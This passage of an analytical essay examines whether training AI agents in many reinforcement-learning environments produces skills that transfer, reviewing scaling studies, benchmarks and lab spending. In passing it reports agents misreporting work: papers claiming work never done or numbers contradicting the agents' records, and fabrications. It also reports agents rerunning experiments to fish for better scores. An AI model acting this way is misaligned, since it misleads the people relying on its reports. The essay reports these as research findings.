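| Test | What the agent does | No environments | 1,978 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL WebSearch | Answers questions with search tools | 7.0% | 47.0% |
| MCPMark Postgres | Works on a database | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| BFCL Multi-Turn | Calls functions over a conversation | 35.4% | 44.5% |
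| τ²-Bench Airline | Serves airline customers | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| Average | | 18.4% | 38.5% |

The final scores for Multi-Turn and Airline come from the main results. In those results, the fully trained model averages 37.7% on the four tests, compared with the 38.5% reported for the curve.

The average rose sharply from 10 to 100 environments and again from 100 to 500, then more slowly up to 1,978. Dong and colleagues think that the first few hundred environments gave the model important kinds of interaction it had not practised, and that later ones mostly made it more reliable.

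Web search alone accounts for half of the total gain. The Postgres test has only 21 tasks, so the rise in its score is equivalent to going from one solved task to about four. Results were more mixed on tests outside these four. The fully trained model's score rose from 34.0% to 72.8% on retail customer service, but it stayed at 4.0% on controlling a web browser and fell from 90.2% to 83.3% on one set of single function calls. On Claw-Eval, a test of realistic assistant work, the model scored 30.5%, and the original model scored 25.6%.

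The curve's scores at zero environments match those of Qwen3-8B as its developer released it. Before reinforcement learning, the team's main recipe trains the model to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, so some of the 20-point gain probably comes from imitation. The reinforcement learning used 5,000 tasks, only two or three for each environment in the full collection. Alongside the curve, the team gives the number of environments at each point but not the number of tasks or the amount of training, so the models trained on more environments may also have had more tasks and more training.

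### Smaller collections that did as well

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with 842 tools, covering areas such as finance, travel and office work. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on all 85. At all three model sizes, scores on BFCL's multi-turn test rose with each increase in the number of environments. Training on all 85 raised the smallest model's score from 16.8% to 28.4%, the middle one's from 33.5% to 48.5% and the largest one's from 41.3% to 49.0%.

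The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain would be two and a half times the second even if every environment were equally useful. The larger subsets probably also contained more tasks, since each environment came with its own tasks.

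The team also tested public models trained on two bigger collections, AWM and EnvScaler. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The collection with the most environments helped least, and the one with the fewest helped most. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide to a collection's value, as the number of tasks was in instruction tuning. This doesn't mean that fewer environments are better, because the training recipes also differed.

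Imitation also accounts for a good part of these gains. It raised the 4-billion-weight model's average from 24.1 to 27.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 30.8. When Xu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning still improved that model's multi-turn function calling by about 8 points, but its τ²-Bench score barely changed, and the 8-billion-weight model's fell from 32.3% to 29.1%.

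Results from different teams also can't be joined into one curve, because teams report different scores for the same models. Xu and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter AWM model at 28.4% on τ²-Bench, about 4 points below the 32.3% of the Qwen model it started from. Dong and colleagues measured AWM at 34.4% and the Qwen model at 26.2%, a gain of about 8 points. They also report an average of 61.8% for their own 8-billion-parameter model on this benchmark, although its scores on the three parts average 54.6%.

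### Holding the amount of training fixed

A fairer test gives every model the same amount of training and varies only the number of environments. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLVE* with 400 environments they wrote by hand. Each is a short program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku grid, and checks the answers. The model replies once and cannot run code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, one program generates a function and differentiates it to create an integration problem, then differentiates the model's answer and checks whether the two derivatives match.

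The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and the training settings were identical. For all four models, accuracy on the test environments rose with the size of the training set. A shortage of training problems can't explain the lower accuracy with smaller sets, because even one environment can generate an unlimited number of problems.

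An environment can still stop being useful once the model has mastered it. A larger collection might then give better results only because the model takes longer to master it. Zeng and colleagues guarded against this by making the problems harder as the model improved. Training began at the easiest level, and each environment added a harder level whenever the model solved 90% of the problems at its current hardest level. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, some were still at level 0 and others had reached level 12. However, the team used only one series of sets, so the results for one and four environments may depend heavily on which environments happened to be in them.

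Training on the full collection of 400 environments also helped ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving on a varied set of about 136,000 problems. Its average on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems added 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. The experiment didn't test whether a few new environments would have helped as much as all 400.

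Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, divided a fixed number of problems in two ways. One copy of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on 20,000 problems that asked for a program to match given inputs and outputs. Another trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other types:

- predict what a program will output;
- find an input that produces a given output;
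- find an input that makes a program fail a test.

The copy trained on all four types did clearly better at mathematics, which neither copy had practised. In programming it did slightly worse when allowed one attempt and better with ten. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the 20,000 mixed problems or 25,000 real ones from programming contests, and it too did better at mathematics after training on the mixed problems. Adding more contest problems did not make up for the lack of variety, as Qwen's scores levelled off early whether it trained on 25,000 of them or 81,000.

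This is good evidence that the choice of problems matters more than their number, but it doesn't establish that variety is the reason. Sancaktar and colleagues did not train a separate model on 20,000 problems of each other type. Predicting a program's output, for example, requires careful step-by-step calculation, so training on that type alone might have improved the model's mathematics just as much.

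A similar comparison for agents used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research built 12 simulated web applications and trained a 9-billion-weight model on recordings of a stronger model using them. Increasing the recordings from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same applications hardly changed the score on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites (54.8% to 55.6%). On a second live-web test, the score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding applications kept helping, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set. Extra recordings are unlikely to explain this benefit, because tripling them within the same applications had so little effect.

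### When more environments make a model worse

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) found that performance can fall as the number of training environments grows. The study trained agents that work with images and text, using 256 training samples per environment. Success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and dropped to 23.6% with 160. Success on the kinds of environment used in training peaked at 66.3% with 40 and dropped to 42.1% with 160. Because both fell, the agents were not trading specialised skill for breadth. Scores also rose and then fell when total training was held fixed, so thin coverage of each environment can't be the whole explanation. Training on a selected mixture of environments worked better than training on all of them.

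Poor environments are one possible cause. Pandya and colleagues built simple and detailed simulations of the same two kinds of website, trained models in them, and tested the models on the real sites. Training in the simple version lowered success on the recipe site Allrecipes from 80% to 75%, while training in the detailed version raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the simple version made no difference and the detailed one raised success from 48% to 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the 5-point fall on Allrecipes could be due to chance, but the 17-point gain on Hugging Face is less likely to be.

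Choosing environments to match a model's weaknesses also seems to help. After the main training, Dong and colleagues tested their 14-billion-weight model in a sample of environments from each of 20 categories and generated new tasks for those where it did badly. Two rounds of this raised its Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1% and its overall BFCL score from 52.4% to 55.8%. *EnvHarness* (2026) reports that targeted environments also helped more than the same number of untargeted ones in software engineering. In that experiment, however, the environments supplied written skills for the model to look up, and its weights did not change.

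### More attempts, more tasks or more sets of rules

Zhang and colleagues define an environment more strictly than these studies do, requiring each new one to have a new set of rules, or rule-set, so some of the environments counted here would not qualify. Their position paper distinguishes adding rule-sets from adding tasks and from adding trajectories, which are recorded attempts at the same tasks. They argue that more trajectories and tasks mainly improve an agent under familiar rules, and that it has to practise under many different rule-sets to cope with unfamiliar ones.

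They also give a formula for how much two environments, E and E′, really differ. Let z be the record of one step, containing what the agent saw, what it did and what feedback it got. Let π be a way of acting and H the number of steps. The distance between the environments is then

d(E, E′) = max over π of D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) )

where D measures how much two probability distributions differ. In words, try every available way of acting in both environments and take the largest difference in what happens. At a distance of zero, the two count as one environment.

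The formula identifies duplicates well but gives too much weight to superficial changes, so someone still has to decide which differences count. If one web shop sells shoes and another sells lamps, an agent sees different text, so the distance is above zero even when every button works the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues treat such differences in content as variations within one rule-set.

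By this definition, most of Zeng and colleagues' environments and all four of Sancaktar and colleagues' are families of tasks, because the model always reads a problem and writes one answer, and only the goal and the grader change. The environments in Dong and colleagues' and Xu and colleagues' collections are closer to new rule-sets, because each has its own tools and data. Even there, the agent calls all the tools in much the same way.

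Kabra and colleagues trained search agents in one invented world, the fictional population described earlier, and tested them in others of the same size that shared no facts with it. The agents did as well in the new worlds as in the old one at every level of difficulty, so one world was enough for that skill. A developer could generate a thousand more such worlds and advertise them as a thousand environments, but the agent would probably learn little from them.

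Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent meant for one stable setting may need only more tasks, and that careful human design is often the quickest way to a good environment. They offer an argument and do not measure the benefit of new rule-sets, which would require a good measure of variety. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers have well-developed ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how diverse a collection of environments is.

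### How coverage alone could produce the curve

A rising curve does not by itself show that skills transfer. Suppose that nothing transfers at all, and a model improves on a test only if its training included an environment with the same kind of tool. Suppose also that each new environment has a 1 in 200 chance of matching any given test. With n environments,

share of tests covered = 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

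| Environments | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | 5% | 39% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

This curve is steep up to 500 and nearly flat afterwards, much like the one Dong and colleagues found. The 1 in 200 figure was chosen to produce that shape, so the match is not evidence that coverage was the cause. But a model that cannot transfer skills could produce the same result.

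Coverage of the tested services is a plausible explanation here. Dong and colleagues took some of their themes from a public catalogue of services that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. MCPMark tests agents on services connected through the same protocol, including GitHub, Notion and Postgres. A training set that includes more of the catalogue is more likely to contain something that closely resembles each tested service.

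The experiment by Zeng and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Their 50 test environments were a random sample of the same 400, all written by one team and many adapted from programming contests. A training set of 256 is much more likely than a set of four to contain a problem similar to any given test problem. The gains on outside benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, but Zeng and colleagues did not vary the number of training environments for those benchmarks.

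Pandya and colleagues found signs of both coverage and transfer. Adding a simulated code-hosting site to an earlier training mixture raised success on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%, while the average over all WebVoyager sites rose from 50.9% to 52.9%. The model thus gained most where the new environment matched the test. Skill with individual controls spread more widely:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar date pickers | Unfamiliar filter panels |
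|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filter panels | 50.7% | 84.1% |

Training on date pickers improved performance on filter panels almost as much as training on filter panels did, and transfer in the other direction was nearly as strong. Some of this improvement may be general progress in using a browser, because the starting model had seen only enough examples to learn the format of its actions. Even so, the transfer was far greater than Xi and colleagues found between whole environments.

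### An experiment to separate the explanations

Separating these explanations would take four training runs from the same starting model, all with the same total number of tasks and attempts. The first run would use ten rule-sets and serve as the baseline. The second would use 1,000 different rule-sets. The third would also use 1,000 nominal environments, but they would be copies of the original ten with new names, data and appearance. The fourth would use 1,000 rule-sets after removing everything similar to the tests, so that a model tested on Postgres would have trained on no databases. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores relative to the baseline:

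| If the benefit comes from | 1,000 rule-sets | 1,000 copies of ten rule-sets | 1,000 rule-sets unlike the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks or attempts | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| More varied content | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Coverage of the tests | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Transfer from varied rules | Gain | No gain | Gain |

The answer is probably a mixture of these explanations, and the size of each gain would show how much each one contributes. The researchers would need to select the ten rule-sets at random several times, because any one selection of ten could be unusually good or bad. They would also need a second series with a fixed number of tasks per environment, because dividing 20,000 tasks among 1,000 environments leaves only 20 for each, which may be too few to learn any of them properly.

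None of the curves so far shows how the transfer ratio changes with the breadth of training, but measuring held-in gain as well would show this. Amodei, like Barnett and colleagues, expects broad training to make models generalise, so they should all expect a large gain even without training environments that resemble the tests. If Patel is right that models still learn mostly what developers train them to do, much of the gain should disappear without those environments.

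Much of the material for this experiment already exists. Dong and colleagues have sorted their environments into 20 broad categories and 50 narrower ones, so they could leave out whole categories at a time. Zhang and colleagues recommend environments that differ in only one respect, such as the available commands or the feedback after a mistake. By training on those, developers would learn which kinds of variety are worth building.

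## What frontier models do on work they were not visibly trained for

Teams working with open models can choose the training environments and measure what changes, but outsiders can't do this with the strongest models because their developers keep the training mixes secret. If a new model edits video far better than the last one, the skill may have come from training on code, or from a thousand video-editing tasks that the company never mentioned. Outsiders can't tell held-in gains from held-out ones, so they can't calculate a transfer ratio. They can still check how broad the gains are and which kinds of work haven't improved.

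### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development, animation and data analysis. It excludes jobs that require teamwork or conversation with the client. The agent receives the freelancer's brief and input files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

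In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects (six). *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 release announcement, reports that the model passed 41.3% (99 projects) at high effort. The other models in Anthropic's table passed between 18% and 21%.

No program could check most of this work automatically, and the fields have little in common with competition mathematics, so the rise is some of the best public evidence of broad progress. But it probably exaggerates how much the underlying skills improved, because a project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be good enough, and the agent gets each one right independently with probability p. Its pass rate is then p¹⁰, so raising p from 0.69 to 0.915 raises the pass rate from about 2.5% to about 41%.

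Many of the early failures that Mazeika and colleagues describe were broken files, missing pieces and unfinished work. An agent can learn to open its own files and check them against the brief in almost any environment, much as Surge AI's model, trained on office work, learned to test its code. Part of the rise may come from these general habits. Better animation or floor plans are harder to explain unless the models practiced in those fields, either in pretraining or in training environments.

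### Time horizons in different subjects

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, puts progress in different fields on a common scale. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is

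probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Even within these subjects, a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

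METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to other fields by using existing benchmarks with some record of how long the tasks take people. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. When they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, but growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of about two years.

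Such a large difference counts against the view that skill in mathematics and code carries over freely. Part of it was due to perception, since a model that misreads a screen fails however well it reasons. Models have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of a later version. But developers spent the same period building environments to teach models to use browsers and office software, so this progress would have happened with or without transfer.

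METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and some that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on the mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but from a much lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

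### Why scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, analysed the scores of dozens of open language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall ranking of models, relies on the same regularity. It gives each model one capability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and then fits

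expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If one number really determined every score, any training that raised it would improve the model at everything. Developers would need few environments. However, scores can also rise together when nothing transfers at all. Suppose that each company trains its model separately on law and on chemistry, and that a company with more money does more of both. Let e be the part of a model's score that comes from its company's overall effort, and u a part that differs by subject:

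law score = e + u₁  chemistry score = e + u₂

If e varies across companies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and u₁ and u₂ vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between the two scores is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

In this example, a lesson in law never helps with chemistry, so even a correlation of 0.8 doesn't establish a strong general ability. Ruan and colleagues' result probably comes from differences in how much text and computation went into pretraining, since they mostly studied base models and few developers were training on large sets of environments at the time.

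Models' departures from the common pattern are more informative. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025) found that the largest dimension after general capability separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Relative to their overall capability, Claude models were strong at agentic work and weak at mathematics and vision. This is what one would expect if Anthropic had trained more heavily on agentic tasks and much of the benefit had not carried over to other kinds of work.

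Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 show both the common movement and its limits:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Other models in the table |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 64.9% | 27.6–39.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9–21.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 74.2% | 57.2–67.7% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, scored by rubric) | 66.1% | 52.0–61.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5–87.2% |
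| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4% | 44.8–72.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads on all six tests, but its lead over the next model ranges from 1 to 25 points. A general improvement could produce such uneven leads, since scores near the top of a test have less room to rise. Adding robotics and freelance-style projects to training that year could also produce them. Anthropic also chose which tests to publish.

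Epoch AI found a similar pattern over time. It found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories deliberately targeted and programs can easily grade. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working without tools. However, there was only about a year of earlier data for that test, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

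### Work with a score and work without one

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations. Their main evidence is an experiment in which agents tried to do AI research from start to finish and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

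Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, reports that Kapoor's team gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 only the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about precisely controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other about a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. It ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method did not work, and reviewed its own work too leniently. The original authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

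Two tests of scientific research show this contrast more clearly because they cover similar sciences in different forms. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents 100 problems from 23 scientific domains. Each problem came with a working starter solution and a numerical measure of success, and agents had up to 12 hours to improve the solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. On average, they passed the expert solution within two hours.

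*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine frontier agents on a less defined task. Each agent wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions from their own unpublished work, along with conditions that a good paper must meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent never did or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

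Laboratories probably did not build environments for all 23 of Xuan's domains, so the high scores are good evidence that skill at improving a measured result transfers to unfamiliar subjects. Welleck's agents had to decide what would count as a result, and they did poorly despite knowing the subject. In these two tests, whether agents were given a result to improve mattered more than the field they worked in. This fits the way developers train agents, which practise raising a score in environments with a grader.

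Models can fail even when they have a clear score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had such a score and 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Combining known methods was not enough here, although it had been for most of Xuan's problems.

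### How well the evidence supports a growing gap

Kapoor and colleagues have good evidence of a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. Two papers by one agent show its performance at only one point, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Welleck's pass rate will stay at zero until some paper meets every condition, so it can't show smaller improvements, and his summary gives no pass rate for human scientists working under the same limits. Claude Opus 4.8 is also well behind the best current models. One researcher quoted in *Nature* thought the agent's software imposed too few constraints on it and stricter software would fix some of the faults. Kapoor's team is still improving that software and plans to repeat the tests.

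The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, is the best counterexample. People judge the work, most of which no program could score, and the top result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. METR also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. Together, these results suggest that models are behind on open-ended work but improving. However, freelance projects come with a detailed brief, while a research question does not specify what to deliver, so progress on freelance projects may be weak evidence of progress on research.

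Models also fall short in fields that they certainly trained on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models efficiently. Code was among the first subjects of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to blame these failures on a lack of coding environments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

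Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models' time horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmark scores suggest. Naam compares a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% reliability, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. But the extrapolation looks too high. METR's longest measured horizon was 27 hours at 50% reliability, and with β = 1 in the curve above, the same model's 80% horizon would be 6.75 hours. This would reduce the gap with OpenAI's figure to about 34 times. When Naam compares matched models, the gap is 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

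The gap is still large, though differences in the tasks explain some of it. METR's human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than a company's own staff, and a real list of jobs may include some that nobody could complete as written. METR also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. More environments in the same style would not necessarily help. Developers may need tasks with vaguer goals and graders that catch what automatic tests miss.

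### Three other explanations for broad gains

Pretraining is the hardest influence to separate from reinforcement learning, because new models often differ from their predecessors in both. For example, Owen and Bye found that GPT-6 Astra, which had learned from more recent text, got the highest score on their task partly by rebuilding from memory the method it was supposed to discover. A company could remove much of the doubt by publishing scores on the same outside tests from just before and just after reinforcement learning. It would first need to teach the earlier version how to format its answers, since unreadable replies distorted several of the small-model experiments. This comparison would still not show how much pretraining helps reinforcement learning itself, since a better base model succeeds more often during training and so learns more from the same environments. To measure that,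 the company would have to train two base models on the same environments.

Hidden environments could explain almost any broad gain. Labs buy simulated workplaces in many fields, and a model that seems to transfer its skills to bookkeeping may have practised bookkeeping. A lab could allow a first check by listing its training categories, with the number of tasks in each and the date training on them began. Suppose a model trained on environments for half of the fields in the Remote Labor Index, and reinforcement learning raised its pass rate by 40 percentage points in those fields and by 20 in the rest. The transfer ratio would be 20/40, or 0.5. The lab could make this estimate more reliable by training a smaller model twice, once with a whole category removed.

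A list of categories would not show how closely the tests resemble the training tasks. Mazeika and colleagues can keep their projects private, but a developer who has never seen them can still commission thousands of similar briefs. To measure the resemblance, the developer would need to find the training tasks most similar to each test project, have an outsider rate how similar they are, and report scores separately for close and distant matches. Evaluators can also reduce the problem without the developer's help by testing models on something invented after training has finished, as Sun, Cao and colleagues did with their programming language for factory puzzles.

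Companies have commercial reasons to withhold all of this. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say how far they rested on redacted material. An outside evaluator could assess transfer under the same arrangement, by inspecting the list of environments and publishing only the gains inside and outside the trained categories.

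## What the laboratories' spending on environments reveals

Outsiders cannot inspect a frontier laboratory's training environments, but they can learn something about what it pays for them. Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument appeared at the start, treats that spending as a sign that skills transfer poorly. The strength of his argument depends on how much the laboratories spend and how much they would spend even if skills transferred well.

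### Discussed, forecast and spent

According to Barber and Denain, the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This is the largest sum reported for environments alone, but there is no public figure for what Anthropic went on to spend.

OpenAI forecast spending $500 million in one year on acquiring training data, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That figure could include licensed text and experts' answers as well as environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) If OpenAI spent $500 million on all its data, and Anthropic spent less than that,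 Anthropic can't have spent the $1 billion it discussed spending on environments. OpenAI may have gone well over its forecast, or Anthropic may have spent far less than it discussed.

The sellers' revenues are better evidence of what customers paid. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents.

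Much larger figures for Mercor are annualised, meaning that they scale a recent period's sales up to a full year. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. When a company is growing this fast, its annualised revenue is far higher than what it has actually taken in. Mercor's revenue for all of 2025 was only about $360 million.

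Most of Mercor's business is expert labour, but it also sells environments, and in July 2026 it bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The purchase will make its later revenue even harder to divide between the two. Experts also write many of the tasks and grading criteria that go into environments, so the two kinds of work overlap. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays an estimate from Forbes of what Chinese laboratories pay American data companies, and that figure is also hard to divide this way.

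Fleet's revenue gives a clearer view of environment sales because the company specialises in environments, building copies of popular applications. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, according to an item in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

| Buyer or seller | Amount | What it covers | Status | Source |
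|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $1 billion in a year | Environments | Discussed | Barber and Denain |
| OpenAI | $500 million in a year | Training data | Forecast | PC Gamer |
| Six largest Chinese laboratories | About $500 million a year | Services from US data-labelling companies | Estimated | EconoTimes |
| Scale AI | Over $1.4 billion in 2024 | Mostly human data | Estimated revenue | Kourabi and Patel |
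| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion, annualised | Human data and environments | Estimated revenue | Kourabi and Patel |
| Mercor | $614 million in half a year | Mostly expert labour | Actual revenue | The Information |
| Fleet | Over $60 million, annualised | Environments | Revenue, from one unnamed person | The Information |

Contract sizes offer a rough check on the $1 billion. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said that contracts were often seven figures a quarter or more. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Spending $1 billion in a year on twelve of them would mean paying each an average of about $21 million a quarter, more than Fleet's quarterly revenue of about $15 million. With thirty suppliers, the average would be about $8 million, within the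 range the founder described. Anthropic could therefore have reached $1 billion only by buying from a large number of companies, placing large orders with companies such as Surge AI, or counting its own staff's work.

That last category is probably growing. One founder described "substantially more in-housing", and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. A laboratory's spending on environments can therefore rise while its suppliers' sales fall. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it needs to buy fewer copies of office software than its rivals, and a small order from Google would not be a sign that its models generalise better.

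Laboratories also spend some of the money on environments for testing models and for recording successful attempts that other models can imitate. One person at a start-up estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. But another founder said that laboratories trailing the leaders were more interested in imitation, because it is much easier to set up than large-scale reinforcement learning.

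### Patel's inference

Dwarkesh Patel uses the inference described at the start to argue against forecasts of rapid AI progress. In his view, if laboratories have to build office skills into models because the models won't soon learn on the job, then AI that can do most human jobs is not close.

Patel considers the reply that laboratories need only automate AI research, because millions of automated researchers could then work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds this implausible and adds that the laboratories' spending doesn't fit it. A model doesn't need a consultant's slide-making skills to do AI research, so a laboratory that pays to teach those skills must expect to need them for some time.

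Patel thinks the training cannot give models the ability that makes people useful, which is to make small judgements in a new job without a training programme designed for each one. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this, but Patel points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently.

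But the macrophage example is about learning after deployment, not transfer during training. A model might go from spreadsheets to legal work with a transfer ratio near 1 and still forget, by the next session, how one laboratory prepares its slides. Its developer would then have a reason to train in useful skills before deployment, even though reinforcement learning had generalised well. Patel may be right that the spending shows developers have little confidence in learning on the job, even if he is wrong that it shows a low transfer ratio.

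### Reasons to buy environments even if skills transfer

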